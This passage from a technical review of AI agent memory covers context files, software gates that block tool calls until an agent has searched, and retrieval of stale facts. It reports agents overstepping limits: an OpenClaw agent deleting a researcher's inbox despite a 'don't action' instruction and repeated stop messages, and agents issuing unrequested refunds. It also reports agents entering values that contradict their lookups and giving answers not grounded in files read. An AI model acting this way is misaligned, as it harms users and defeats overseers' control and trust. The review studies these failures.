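If the search fails, runs out of time or finds nothing relevant enough, the model receives the user's message unchanged. The conversation continues, but neither the user nor the agent can tell whether the search failed or found nothing relevant. OpenClaw reports no test of whether the plugin improves answers. It justifies the plugin on the grounds that agents sometimes don't search when they should, which the counts from Vercel and Codeminer42 support.

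### When loaded text makes no difference

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) found nothing like the benefit that automatic loading had in Vercel's test, so developers can't assume that loading everything that fits will help as much. The academic study tested files such as `AGENTS.md` on 438 programming tasks from real Python projects, using four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2.

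Of the tasks, 300 came from popular projects that had no such file, and the agents worked on them either without one or with one generated by a model. The other 138 came from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written their own files, so the agents were also tested with those. Compared with having no file, generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and about 2 points on the second, and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files raised the agents' costs by an average of 20% on the first set and 23% on the second.

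The agents had paid attention to the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not. Some of that gap may exist because files are more likely to mention `uv` in projects that are set up for it. But agents also ran more tests and used more project-specific tools when they had a file. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, even ran commands to find and read the file when its contents were already in the context window.

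The loaded text changed what the agents did without making them more successful, probably because it contained little they could not find out anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the projects' other documentation before the agents started work. Generated files then improved success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' own files. Vercel had gone much further by choosing features that the models had never seen in training, and its index led to documentation matched to the installed version. The two results are compatible because loaded text helps when it supplies something the agent lacks and can't easily work out, and Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks seldom depended on such information.

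*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a later study with newer models, suggests the same. It compared no project notes, notes that were always in context, and notes that the agent could open when it wanted, with a hint to consult them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs respectively, and Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 59%, 57% and 53%. The study had only 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri estimates that it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. But when Khatri examined the near misses, he found that the agents had failed at design and precise implementation, and he found no missing fact that a project file could have supplied.

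One of Khatri's three projects resembles the PHPUnit case. Its notes included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the notes, Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt. This fell to 2.44 with the notes always loaded and 1.67 when the agent could open them on demand. The count covers only a few tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory. The pass rate did not improve, so a test that measured only final success would have missed the time saved. Unlike in Vercel's result, loading the notes automatically did no better than letting the agent open them.

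None of these studies establishes how the newest models behave. Codeminer42 tested Claude Opus 4.6, but several newer Claude models have come out since, and the 33% from that test may already be too low for them.

### Agents that have only one source

Wix's *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals* examines what happens once agents consult their guidance. Wix, which makes a website builder, had agents write extensions and scripts for its platform. Some agents could read only the ordinary documentation, some only a corrected version of it, and some only the skills packaged with Wix's developer tools. Wix ran each task three times in each condition. Because no agent had to choose between sources, the test doesn't measure how often agents search voluntarily.

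On extension-building tasks, agents with the corrected documentation completed 85% and agents with skills completed 78%. On scripting tasks, both completed 80%. The comparison favors the documentation because the technical writers who maintain it ran the test and had corrected it after studying where agents failed, while the skills stayed the same. The agents also judged for themselves whether they had finished a task.

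One skill contained instructions to build a widget with a React-based library, but the project template used Wix's own system. An agent following them built the React version, found that it didn't match the template and started again, using 94% more tokens than the agent with the corrected documentation. When a skill matched the product, agents used 30% to 50% fewer tokens than those reading the documentation.

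Wix also found that agents with a skill improvised less. They followed the skill's method closely and were less likely to look for a simpler one in unusual cases, whereas several agents with only the documentation found more direct solutions. Wix gives no count of these cases. When Vercel's agents had to invoke the skill first, they also held to the documented pattern and overlooked what the project needed.

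## Software that blocks action until the agent has searched

A gate is software that sits between the agent and its tools and blocks certain calls until a required earlier step is on record. When a prompt told agents to look something up, they did so from a third of the time to nearly always. A working gate raises that rate to 100% for the actions it covers.

Three papers from 2026 test software that blocks an action until the agent has met a prerequisite, such as checking a distance before booking a trip. None of the prerequisites is a search of persistent memory. The same logic applies directly to memory searches, but the measured effects may differ.

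### How a gate decides

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes how software can check a tool call that an agent proposes before running it. The software adds the call to a copy of the record of earlier calls and checks this longer record against each rule. If the record breaks no rule, the call runs. Otherwise, the software blocks the call and returns a message explaining why, and the agent chooses another action, as it would after any failed call. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same record always gives the same result.

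The rules are in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. A memory-first rule is short:

`(¬act) W search`

Here `act` is the guarded action, such as running the tests, and `search` is a memory search. The sign ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". The agent does not act until it has searched, and if it never searches, it never acts. The ordinary "until" would also require a search to happen eventually. A session in which the agent only explained a file, and needed neither the tests nor the memory, would then break the rule.

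In the PHPUnit case, the rule allows the first of these sequences and stops the second:

| Step | Allowed sequence | Refused sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the configuration file: runs | Read the configuration file: runs |
| 2 | Search memory for the test procedure: runs | Run the tests: refused, because no search is on record |
| 3 | Run the tests: runs | |

The second agent can still recover by searching and trying again. Both agents were free to read the project before searching, which gave better results in Vercel's test than searching first.

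A gate can enforce the rule that an agent must search before acting, because acting first breaks the rule no matter what the agent does later. If a rule instead requires the agent to save a summary at some point, the gate has no single call to refuse, because the agent could still comply until the session ends. Elkoussy and Perez leave such rules to be checked against the finished record.

The developer also has to define `act`, which is easy when the action has its own tool, such as `process_refund`. But coding agents usually run everything through one general command tool, so the gate has to recognize a test run from the text of the command. A pattern that looks for `phpunit` will miss a project script that calls PHPUnit but doesn't have `phpunit` in its name.

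### Requiring a new search after compaction

One search satisfies the basic rule for the rest of the session. An agent might look up the test command at step 2 and lose it at step 80, when the software compacts the conversation and the summary omits it. The gate would still let the agent run a half-remembered version. A longer rule closes the gate again:

`((¬act) W search) ∧ G(compact → ((¬act) W search))`

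Here ∧ means "and", G means "at every point", and the arrow means "if ... then". The first half is the original rule, and the second half applies it again from each compaction onward. The sequence search, act, compact, act therefore fails at its last step, while search, act, compact, search, act passes. Compaction is not a tool call, so the software has to add an entry to the record for each compaction.

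The rule can also limit which actions a search permits. In the travel example in *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), the agent must check the distance before booking, and the software tracks each route separately, so a check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. A memory gate could likewise require one search for the test procedure and another for the deployment procedure. The software would then need to identify which procedure a query was about, which is simple if the search tool has a field for it but unreliable if the software has to judge from free text.

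### What enforcement did to compliance and correct answers

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures written out in the prompt. In a typical one, the agent must fetch a list of numbers, send the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and add up the results. The tools have names such as `tool_a` and do fixed arithmetic, so an agent cannot guess the procedure from what the tools are for. They used 12 kinds of procedure at five levels of difficulty, with correct sequences of 2 to 50 tool calls.

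The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies. If a procedure has rules with weights w, then

C = 1 − (sum of the weights of the broken rules) / (sum of all the weights)

Rules about order carry more weight than rules about exact values, so that one early arithmetic slip does not ruin the score.

Without a gate, the agents mostly chose the right tools and called them about the right number of times, but often in the wrong order. The checks closest to "search before acting" compare the positions of two calls. Models failed between 20% and 86% of these checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 69% but still gave the right final answer in 94% of its runs. Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, since an agent also breaks the order if it bundles several calls into one step when the procedure requires them one at a time.

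The first form of enforcement blocks a call with a warning, but if the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, the software treats this as a deliberate override and runs the call. The second has no override and ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance, no gate | Compliance, warning gate | Correct, no gate | Correct, warning gate | Correct, gate that ends runs |
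|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

The warning gate raised compliance for five of the seven models. Correct answers rose by about 2 points on average, but only because two models made large gains. The other five became less accurate. Elkoussy and Perez write that this form of enforcement helps most models on accuracy as well as compliance, but their own accuracy figures contradict this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23 points of accuracy because the gate blocked the approach it had been using to reach correct answers.

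Ending runs was even worse and lowered accuracy for every model. In real work, stopping an agent halfway through a multi-step transaction could also leave the system in an inconsistent state, a risk that an arithmetic test doesn't measure.

Agents seldom used the override. They repeated the blocked call after about 1% of warnings about sequence. But one model, Gemma-4-26B, triggered roughly three-quarters of those warnings, so the figure is weak evidence about the others.

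Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a model. Such training might reduce the need for blocking. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 simplified tasks. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from the right answer and a quarter from closeness to the correct sequence of calls. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 13% to 57% and compliance from 0.56 to 0.78, while the average number of calls fell from about 50 to 9. On two patterns the model had not seen in training, accuracy rose from 8% to 46%. Because the three rewards were combined, it is unclear how much the compliance score contributed, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a large model.

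### Telling the agent what to do next

An agent that receives only a refusal may be unable to proceed. Anand and colleagues describe a task in which the user asks for a business-class flight that company rules forbid. AgentSpec, an earlier system that blocks calls without suggesting an alternative, stopped the booking in 13 of 20 runs, and 5 runs ended with no flight. In another case, a system that uses a language model to judge calls blocked 50 in a row, including simple lookups, because the model had misread the manual.

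MENTOR adds guidance to the gate. A language model translates a manual written for people into temporal rules and limits on the values a call may contain. A second model writes sample sequences and labels each as compliant or not. Software compares those labels with the results of applying the rules, and a third model settles the remaining disagreements. Agreement is some evidence, but not proof, that the rules match the manual.

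The software uses the rules to work out, at each point in the task, which calls would break a requirement and which would advance an unmet one. If the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the software blocks the call and sends back the sentence of the manual that the agent violated, along with the exact call to make first, with the two cities filled in. If an allowed call leaves something undone, the software returns a reminder with the result.

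MENTOR also blocks the call that ends the task while a requirement is unmet. This lets a gate handle a rule such as "save a summary at some point", which gives it no earlier call to block. The block eventually lapses so that an agent that cannot meet the requirement can still stop. On the main benchmark, this happens after 25 calls.

Anand and colleagues report the share of tasks on which all five of an agent's runs succeeded. Across four sets of tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's share rose from 62% to 77%, 49% to 63%, 21% to 40% and 34% to 61%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share rose by 3 to 14 percentage points on the same sets.

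The best test of guidance itself compares AgentSpec and MENTOR using rules written by the same translation process. Averaged over four open-weight models and the four sets of tasks, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded was 32% without a gate, 33% with AgentSpec and 47% with MENTOR. Blocking alone therefore made almost no difference here. Guidance may not account for the whole difference between the two systems, since MENTOR also uses a language model to interpret results written in ordinary prose, while AgentSpec relies on fixed keywords. The size of the gain for any one model is also uncertain, because the paper gives two success rates for Qwen3 without a gate on the same office-operations tasks, 45% in one table and 28% in another.

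Performance depends heavily on which model writes the rules. Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the operations tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote them, and on 34% when a Claude Sonnet model did. A gate applies a mistaken rule every time, whereas an agent may recognize a mistaken instruction in a prompt and ignore it.

When a memory-first gate blocks a command, the refusal could simply name the search tool and suggest a query, such as "test procedure for this project". The agent would then have no reason to guess again at the command.

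### What the record of calls can prove

A gate that blocks action until the agent has searched can confirm that a search took place, but not that the query was relevant or that the agent understood the results. An agent about to run the tests can satisfy the gate's condition, `(¬act) W search`, by searching for something unrelated, ignoring the results and running the command it had already planned.

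A second experiment by Elkoussy and Perez shows how often agents give correct answers that are not fully supported by the files they opened. They asked three models where a function or class was defined in 16 public Python projects. The agents could list folders and open files, and the prompt told them to read the code and not rely on memory. An answer counted as grounded if every file path, function and identifier in it had appeared in a file the agent opened. Qwen3.5-397B was right 50% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 49%, but none of their correct answers was grounded.

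Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the models recalled the answers from training, and they write in support that correct answers became rarer as the projects became less popular. Their detailed results show the reverse, with 52% correct on the least popular projects and 24% on the most popular. Popular projects tend to be larger, which could explain some of this, but the pattern does not support recall. Many agents also answered from the folder listing alone, which can reveal where a function probably is but does not count as evidence under the definition. A long answer also fails if it mentions one extra name that the agent never read. "Ungrounded" answers therefore range from pure recall to reasonable inference.

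A stricter prompt told the agents to state only what they had read and to answer "I don't know" otherwise. More answers then passed the grounding check, but mostly because refusals pass when they name nothing to verify. Of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded answers under this prompt, 92% were refusals. Grounded answers can also be wrong. In 48% of its runs under the ordinary prompt, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave an incorrect answer that passed the check. Typically it opened a file and named it as the function's location, but the function was somewhere else.

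When results have a fixed format, a gate can check whether the agent's action matches them, as well as the order of calls. Anand and colleagues ran agents on a patient-registration task from an existing benchmark. The agent must look up details such as insurance status and then register the patient with the values it found. Agents often made the lookups and then entered different values. The benchmark did not detect this because its registration tool returned the correct outcome whatever the agent entered. Among the runs scored as successful, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that did not match the lookups.

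A gate that required only the lookups could have passed all of these runs. MENTOR had a rule that compared the values, and no successful run under that rule contained a mismatch. In the PHPUnit case, a similar rule could require the agent's command to match one that the search returned. That would enforce Ostico's instruction to use stored commands exactly, even when the stored command was out of date.

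### Retrieving a policy, following it and enforcing it

Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured retrieval, compliance and enforcement separately. They work for the company that sells Skilder, the system under test. The experiments used a simulated authorization layer based on Skilder's design, and the tools returned prepared data.

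The task is a customer complaint about a service outage. Company policy requires the agent to confirm what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent offers a 50% service credit. It may refund up to $500 only if the customer declines both offers. An agent could not work out this order from general knowledge, so it had to call a tool that returned the policy, as its instructions told it to.

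Stettler and colleagues compared three setups. In the first, the agent saw every tool from the start. In the second, a coordinator handed work to specialist agents. In the third, which used Skilder, the agent first loaded a role, such as first-line support, and could then use only that role's tools. Six models each made five attempts per setup, so each setup had 30 trials. Software scored the recorded actions.

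Scenario 11 tested whether the agent retrieved the policy and took the first steps. Agents retrieved the policy in 89 of 90 trials, but succeeded in only 22 of 30 with all tools visible, 12 of 30 with specialists and 19 of 30 with Skilder. They most often failed by describing the extension to the customer without calling the tool that records the offer.

In Scenario 12, the customer turned down the extension and pressed for a refund. All three setups retrieved the policy in every one of their 30 trials, but the agents completed the procedure in only 20, 9 and 19 trials, or 48 of 90 overall. A gate that required the agent to retrieve the policy would not have blocked any action here, so it would not have prevented any of the 42 failures. Most of those failures were omissions, since agents paid a refund before the customer had declined the credit in only 5 of the 90 trials.

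Scenario 13 continued to the point where a refund could be valid. In two of the setups, a guard enforced the steps of the policy itself, blocking any refund until the ticket, the extension and the credit were on record.

| Setup | Refunds paid too early | Trials with a blocked refund | Blocked, then completed validly | Whole task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools visible | 9 of 30 | – | – | 20 of 30 |
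| Specialist agents | 18 of 30 | – | – | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder, no guard | 5 of 30 | – | – | 25 of 30 |
| All tools visible, with guard | 0 of 30 | 8 | 6 | 27 of 30 |
| Skilder, with guard | 0 of 30 | 12 | 8 | 24 of 30 |

The guard eliminated early refunds, as it would if the code worked, so its effect on the whole task is more informative. With all tools visible, successes rose from 20 to 27. Five of the seven additional successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5. With Skilder, successes fell from 25 to 24. Haiku improved there too, but Ministral 3 14B fell from 5 of 5 to 2 of 5. The guard blocked a refund in 20 trials, and 6 of those never reached a valid refund. Five attempts per model are too few to say much about any single model.

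The best result came from a plain guard with no Skilder roles, so Stettler and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit comes from the guard and not from Skilder. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 succeeded in every Scenario 13 trial with all tools visible, with or without the guard. For models this strong, the reason to add a guard is to prevent rare failures, which a test of this size would seldom catch.

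A gate also enforces only the rule someone wrote. In another scenario, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund from an agent whose limit was $500, and the correct response was to pay nothing and pass the request to a person. Skilder's limit held in all 60 trials, but in nine of them the agent issued an unrequested partial refund of $500, which was within the limit but violated the procedure.

Mandatory preliminary steps can also make agents fail more often at routine work. Skilder requires the agent to open a catalogue and load a role before it can use any business tool, much as a memory gate requires a search. On four routine support tasks, agents passed 229 of 240 trials with all tools visible and 198 with Skilder. Nearly all of the drop came from two weaker models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Ministral 3 14B, which often failed to complete the extra steps. The other four models passed 159 of 160 trials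 without those steps and 157 with them.

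## What the search returns

Software can force an agent to search its memory, but the search may still return an outdated record, a record about something else, or nothing. The result depends on which records were saved in earlier sessions and how the search ranks them. Most memory searches rank records by their similarity to the query, whether or not the records are still true.

### How a search ranks records

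The oldest method is keyword matching. A standard formula, BM25, scores a record higher when it contains more of the query's words, and gives rare words more weight. Keyword matching works well for error codes and customer numbers but badly when the query and the record use different words. In VelvetShark's example, a keyword search for "the pricing decision" misses a note that reads "we picked the $29 tier".

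An embedding model solves that problem by turning each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The search compares the query's vector with each record's vector, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

OpenClaw uses both methods. According to *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, it cuts the agent's notes into overlapping chunks of about 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), runs the two searches at the same time and adds their scores:

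score = 0.7 × vector score + 0.3 × keyword score

Two further adjustments can then change the order. OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference* lists both as off by default, but in the newer version that OpenClaw's *Memory search* describes, both are on. One reduces the weight of dated notes by half every 30 days. The other penalizes near-duplicates, so that five copies of the same note don't fill the results. After choosing the top result, the search rescores every remaining candidate:

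new score = 0.7 × relevance − 0.3 × (greatest overlap with a result already chosen)

Overlap here is the number of distinct words that two chunks share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together.

### Two addresses with almost the same score

Suppose an agent has to send a replacement to a customer, Maria Lopez, who has moved house. It searches for "What is Maria Lopez's delivery address?" Its memory contains these three notes, with invented scores:

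| Note | Vector score | Keyword score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address for Maria Lopez: 14 Elm Street (old) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.761 |
| Delivery address for Maria Lopez: 9 Harbour Road (current) | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.754 |
| Parcels for Maria Lopez go to the side door | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.700 |

The two address notes match the same words in the query. They differ only in the address, which the query cannot contain because it is what the agent is looking for. The note with the old address ranks first by 0.007, and another embedding model might well reverse the order. Neither score reflects the note's age.

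The near-duplicate penalty makes things worse. The two address notes share 5 of their 11 distinct words, an overlap of 0.45, so the current address drops to 0.7 × 0.754 − 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.39. The note about the side door overlaps less with the old address (3 of 14 words, or 0.21), so it scores about 0.43 and moves into second place. If the search returned only two results, the agent would get the old address and directions to the side door. OpenClaw also rescales the relevance scores before applying the penalty. This calculation omits that step, but the penalty works in the same direction.

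Reducing the weight of older notes fixes the order if both addresses are in dated daily notes. But OpenClaw exempts curated files such as `MEMORY.md`, because they are meant to hold lasting facts. If the old address is in `MEMORY.md` and the new one is in a daily note from a month ago, the current address's score falls to 0.377 while the old one's stays at 0.761. This is quite likely to happen, because a customer's address looks like a lasting fact even though it can change.

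### How often the old value comes first

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this problem on real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for or who held a political office. The benchmark stored every version of each fact in chronological order, then queried the store for the current one. On the 468 facts in the final test, embedding search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search 59%. Both searches almost always found the right person or organization.

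An obvious remedy is to take the two best matches and put the newer one first. This raised the share of correct top results from 46% to 93%. But an agent reads more than the top result, so Murshed also gave the top five to a language model and asked it the question. With the remedy, GLM-4.6's accuracy rose only from 61% to 68%, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 56% to 33%. The outdated versions were still in the results, and the models had no way to tell which version was current. When Murshed reversed the order of the results, the remedy raised Qwen's accuracy by 14 points instead of lowering it by 23, possibly because Qwen tended to treat the last statement it read as the latest.

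Showing the year beside each statement raised both models to about 96%, even with the original ranking. Replacing the old statement in the store whenever a new one arrived raised them to 97% or 98% without any dates.

Replacement works only if the software recognizes that a new statement is about a fact it has already stored, which is easy when every statement gives the full name. Murshed then changed the later statements to use short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", as people do in real notes. The share of correct top results fell from 97% to 17% for a store that looked for exact names, and from 86% to 51% for one that merged statements with similar embeddings. Matching fragments of names gave 71%, and applying the same matching to the query raised this to 83%. In Maria Lopez's case, a note that reads "Lopez has moved to 9 Harbour Road" might neither replace the old address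 nor rank above it.

These facts are tidier than most of what agents store, because each had one correct value per year and templates generated the sentences. The two models that read the results are not among the strongest.

### Testing memory through actions

An agent can answer a question correctly and still take the wrong action. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026), a July preprint, introduces MERIT, a benchmark that scores what an agent does with its tools in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance tasks.

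Each episode is one session with a scripted user and a small database that the agent can change. Episodes come in linked groups of four to six. In an early episode, the user might agree on a partial refund but tell the agent not to pay it yet. In the hardest version of the benchmark, a later episode changes the amount. In a final episode, the agent must pay the refund, but the user doesn't restate the amount, so the agent has to get it from memory. Other episodes require no memory and show whether the agent can use the tools at all.

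The test is valid only if memory is the sole source of the fact. When the software generates a group of episodes, it checks that the required value does not appear in the final episode's inputs or in the initial database. Mishra and Mishra found another leak in early runs. Some agents paid refunds as soon as the user mentioned them, so the final episode counted as a success because the database already showed the payment. The benchmark now counts a success only if the agent makes the required change during the final episode. Without memory, agents in the pilot completed 83% to 100% of the independent tasks but none of the tasks that depended on an earlier episode.

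Mishra and Mishra compared five memory designs with having no memory:

- Full replay loads the transcripts of all earlier episodes in order.
- Retrieval searches past episodes by embedding similarity.
- A summary, which a model rewrites after every episode.
- A fact store, in which a model extracts facts and a new value overwrites the old one.
- A hybrid combines the fact store with retrieval.

The pilot covered 9,940 episodes with gpt-4.1-mini, testing a simple version of each design and then a more realistic one. The main experiment added 13,500 episodes with three models, for a total of 23,440 scored episodes at a cost of $42.57. In that experiment, gpt-4.1-mini did the summarizing and extraction for every agent, so only the agent's own model varied.

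### Success on updated facts

This table shows how often agents succeeded in the main experiment when the fact had changed. The gpt-4.1-mini figures are averages of three runs.

| Memory design | Task area | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Customer support | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| | IT operations | 95% | 45% | 38% |
| | Personal assistance | 30% | 60% | 37% |
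| Summary | Customer support | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| | IT operations | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| | Personal assistance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact store | Customer support | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| | IT operations | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| | Personal assistance | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Retrieval was worse on average and much less predictable. Every model had at least one area where it succeeded 60% of the time or less, but the weakest area differed between models. Gpt-4.1-mini's three customer support runs had success rates of 45%, 90% and 75%, so a developer who ran the test only once could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how well retrieval worked.

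The fact store did better because it resolved the conflict when the new value arrived. The summary had the same advantage, since a model that rewrites it after each episode keeps the latest value. Retrieval left the agent to resolve the conflict later, and the search results did not show which value was newer.

Full replay also kept every old value, yet it succeeded 100% of the time in this experiment, so accumulating records can't be the whole problem. In a transcript, the agent reads the first refund amount and then the conversation that changed it, so the order shows which amount is current. A search returns the two passages without that order. Murshed's result supports this explanation, because there too the old values did little harm once their years were visible to the model.

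The hybrid did worse than its own fact store for the same reason. The fact store supplied the current value, but retrieval then put the old one back beside it. In the pilot, the fact store succeeded on 75% to 100% of the updated-fact tasks, depending on the area, and the hybrid on 50% to 80%.

### Correct values that the agent did not use

Mishra and Mishra also checked whether agents used the current value when the search returned it. In the pilot's updated-fact tasks, retrieval returned the current value in 55 final episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. It ignored the value in the other 25, an ignore rate of 0.45.

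The pilot's success rates move in steps of five points, which implies 20 such tasks in each area, or 60 in total. If so, the search missed the current value only about 5 times, and in another 25 tasks the agent had the right value in its context window but did something else. A developer who measured only whether the search found the right record would have scored this memory at about 92%, although agents completed just half the tasks.

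"Ignore" is a broad term for what the agents did. In the logs, some chose the old value, some averaged the two and some asked the user which was right. Asking is a sensible response to two conflicting refund amounts, but MERIT scores it as a failure.

The true ignore rate is probably somewhat below the measured 0.45. Software looked for the exact value in the agent's tool calls, and one person who checked 100 episodes by hand agreed with it in 93. In the other seven, the agent had used the value, typically in a different format, and the software had missed it.

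### Stale records, extraction errors and cost

In a separate customer support test, Mishra and Mishra added stale records to the store. When 30% of the records were stale, the hybrid's success rate fell by 25 points. This was the only statistically significant loss after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

The fact store lost 20 points when a language model extracted the facts, though this result was no longer significant after the correction. It lost no more than 5 points with hand-written patterns, because these happened to be too rigid to match the corrupted records.

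Differences between two versions of one design were sometimes larger than differences between designs. The first summary cut off old text and succeeded on 0%, 15% and 0% of updated-fact tasks in the three areas. When a model wrote the summary, it succeeded on 100%, 70% and 100%. But in IT operations, replacing the fact store's patterns with a model lowered success on tasks that required several facts from 100% to 40%, because the model missed facts that the patterns had caught. The findings about "retrieval" or "fact stores" therefore rest on one reasonable version of each.

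All the designs were cheap. These are the costs per episode for the easiest customer support tasks, including the memory's own model calls:

| Memory design | Cost per episode |
|---|---|
| None | $0.00046 |
| Fact store | $0.00066 |
| Retrieval | $0.00073 |
| Summary | $0.00095 |
| Hybrid | $0.00111 |
| Full replay | $0.00126 |

In customer support, each extra dollar spent on the fact store produced about 4,800 more successes. In IT operations, retrieval was the best value, at about 6,600 per dollar. Full replay produced only 1,200 to 1,700 per dollar, depending on the area, and its cost grows with the length of the history. A single refund sent for the wrong amount would cost far more than the difference in cost between any two designs.

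### Do newer models have the same problem?

The three models in the main experiment were fairly small or old by mid-2026, and each combination had about 20 dependent tasks per run, so one task moves a result by about five points. Mishra and Mishra therefore repeated the updated-fact test in customer support with two newer models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded on 75% of tasks with retrieval, 90% with the hybrid and 100% with the summary, the fact store or full replay. This matches the pattern in the main experiment, but it is a single test in one area.

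Even with full replay, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on only 75% of these tasks, while the smaller models reached 100%. In the transcripts, it quoted the new refund amount from memory but declined to pay it. It said the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating the user's claim, and it asked for a supervisor's confirmation. Mishra and Mishra call this arguably correct, since a customer who raises an agreed refund from one session to the next looks much like someone committing fraud. Neither newer model succeeded on any of these tasks without memory.

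### What overwriting can destroy

If someone impersonates Maria Lopez and gives a false address, a store that overwrites old records will lose the real one. *MoM* (2026) raises this objection and argues that stores should keep superseded records as evidence of where the current value came from, but exclude them from the active results.

Murshed tested several systems on a smaller set of 150 facts and found that both approaches can fail. ERASE has a language model examine the five stored facts nearest to each new statement and decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. When GLM-4.6 made the decisions, a current value came first 95% of the time. When Qwen2.5-14B made them, it also deleted facts about people the new statement had not mentioned, and the results contained no version, old or new, of 13% of the facts.

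Graphiti keeps old facts and marks them as no longer valid, which is close to what *MoM* recommends. But its default search doesn't use those marks, and it put a current value first only 35% of the time. When Murshed ranked the valid facts first, this rose to 83%.

### Records that were never written

Better ranking can't retrieve a record that nobody stored. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. Fortune (2026) reported on 23 February that the agent had deleted her entire inbox after ignoring an instruction to ask first. Yue's post from the same day, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, describes the agent "speedrun deleting" the inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that the agent attempted to delete emails, so the extent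 of the loss is uncertain.

Yue explained the cause in a follow-up that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. She had told the agent in chat to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary omitted the instruction. Du illustrated the same kind of loss with an invented rule about a production database.

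A memory search could not have recovered the instruction, because it existed only in the conversation and OpenClaw searches only the agent's memory files by default. The original messages remain on disk after compaction, and users can choose to include past conversations in the search. Even then, the agent would have needed a reason to look, and with the instruction missing from its context window, nothing suggested that it lacked permission.

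Compaction may not explain the whole incident. According to Willison, screenshots show Yue telling the agent to stop several times within a few minutes while it kept running deletion commands. She sent those messages after the summary had dropped the first instruction. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue recalls removing every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wonders whether she missed one. VelvetShark says the agent later wrote a rule into `MEMORY.md` requiring explicit approval before it acts on a plan. Because OpenClaw loads that file automatically, the rule will survive the next compaction, though the agent could still disobey it.

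OpenClaw's reminder to save important notes before compaction is meant to prevent this kind of loss, but it doesn't always run. VelvetShark calculates that with a 200,000-token context window and the default settings, the reminder runs at about 176,000 tokens. If a session is at 170,000 and one tool result adds 35,000, the session exceeds the window before the reminder can run. OpenClaw then compacts everything immediately, before the agent can save anything. VelvetShark recommends a larger reserve, which moves the reminder to 156,000 tokens.

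Some records go missing because the agent tries to save them and fails. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, measured how often models produced badly formatted output when updating a memory store. With a memory system called Nemori, the rate was 18% for GPT-4o mini and 30% for the much smaller Qwen-2.5-3B. With the simpler SimpleMem, it was 1% and 5%. They warn that failed updates can corrupt the store while the agent keeps conversing normally. Their figures count errors that backup software could often repair, so the share of records lost must be lower.

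An incomplete store is also hard to recognize from its search results. A similarity search ranks only what was saved, so if Maria Lopez's new address was never saved, the search returns her old one with a high score.

### Duplicates, expiry and decay

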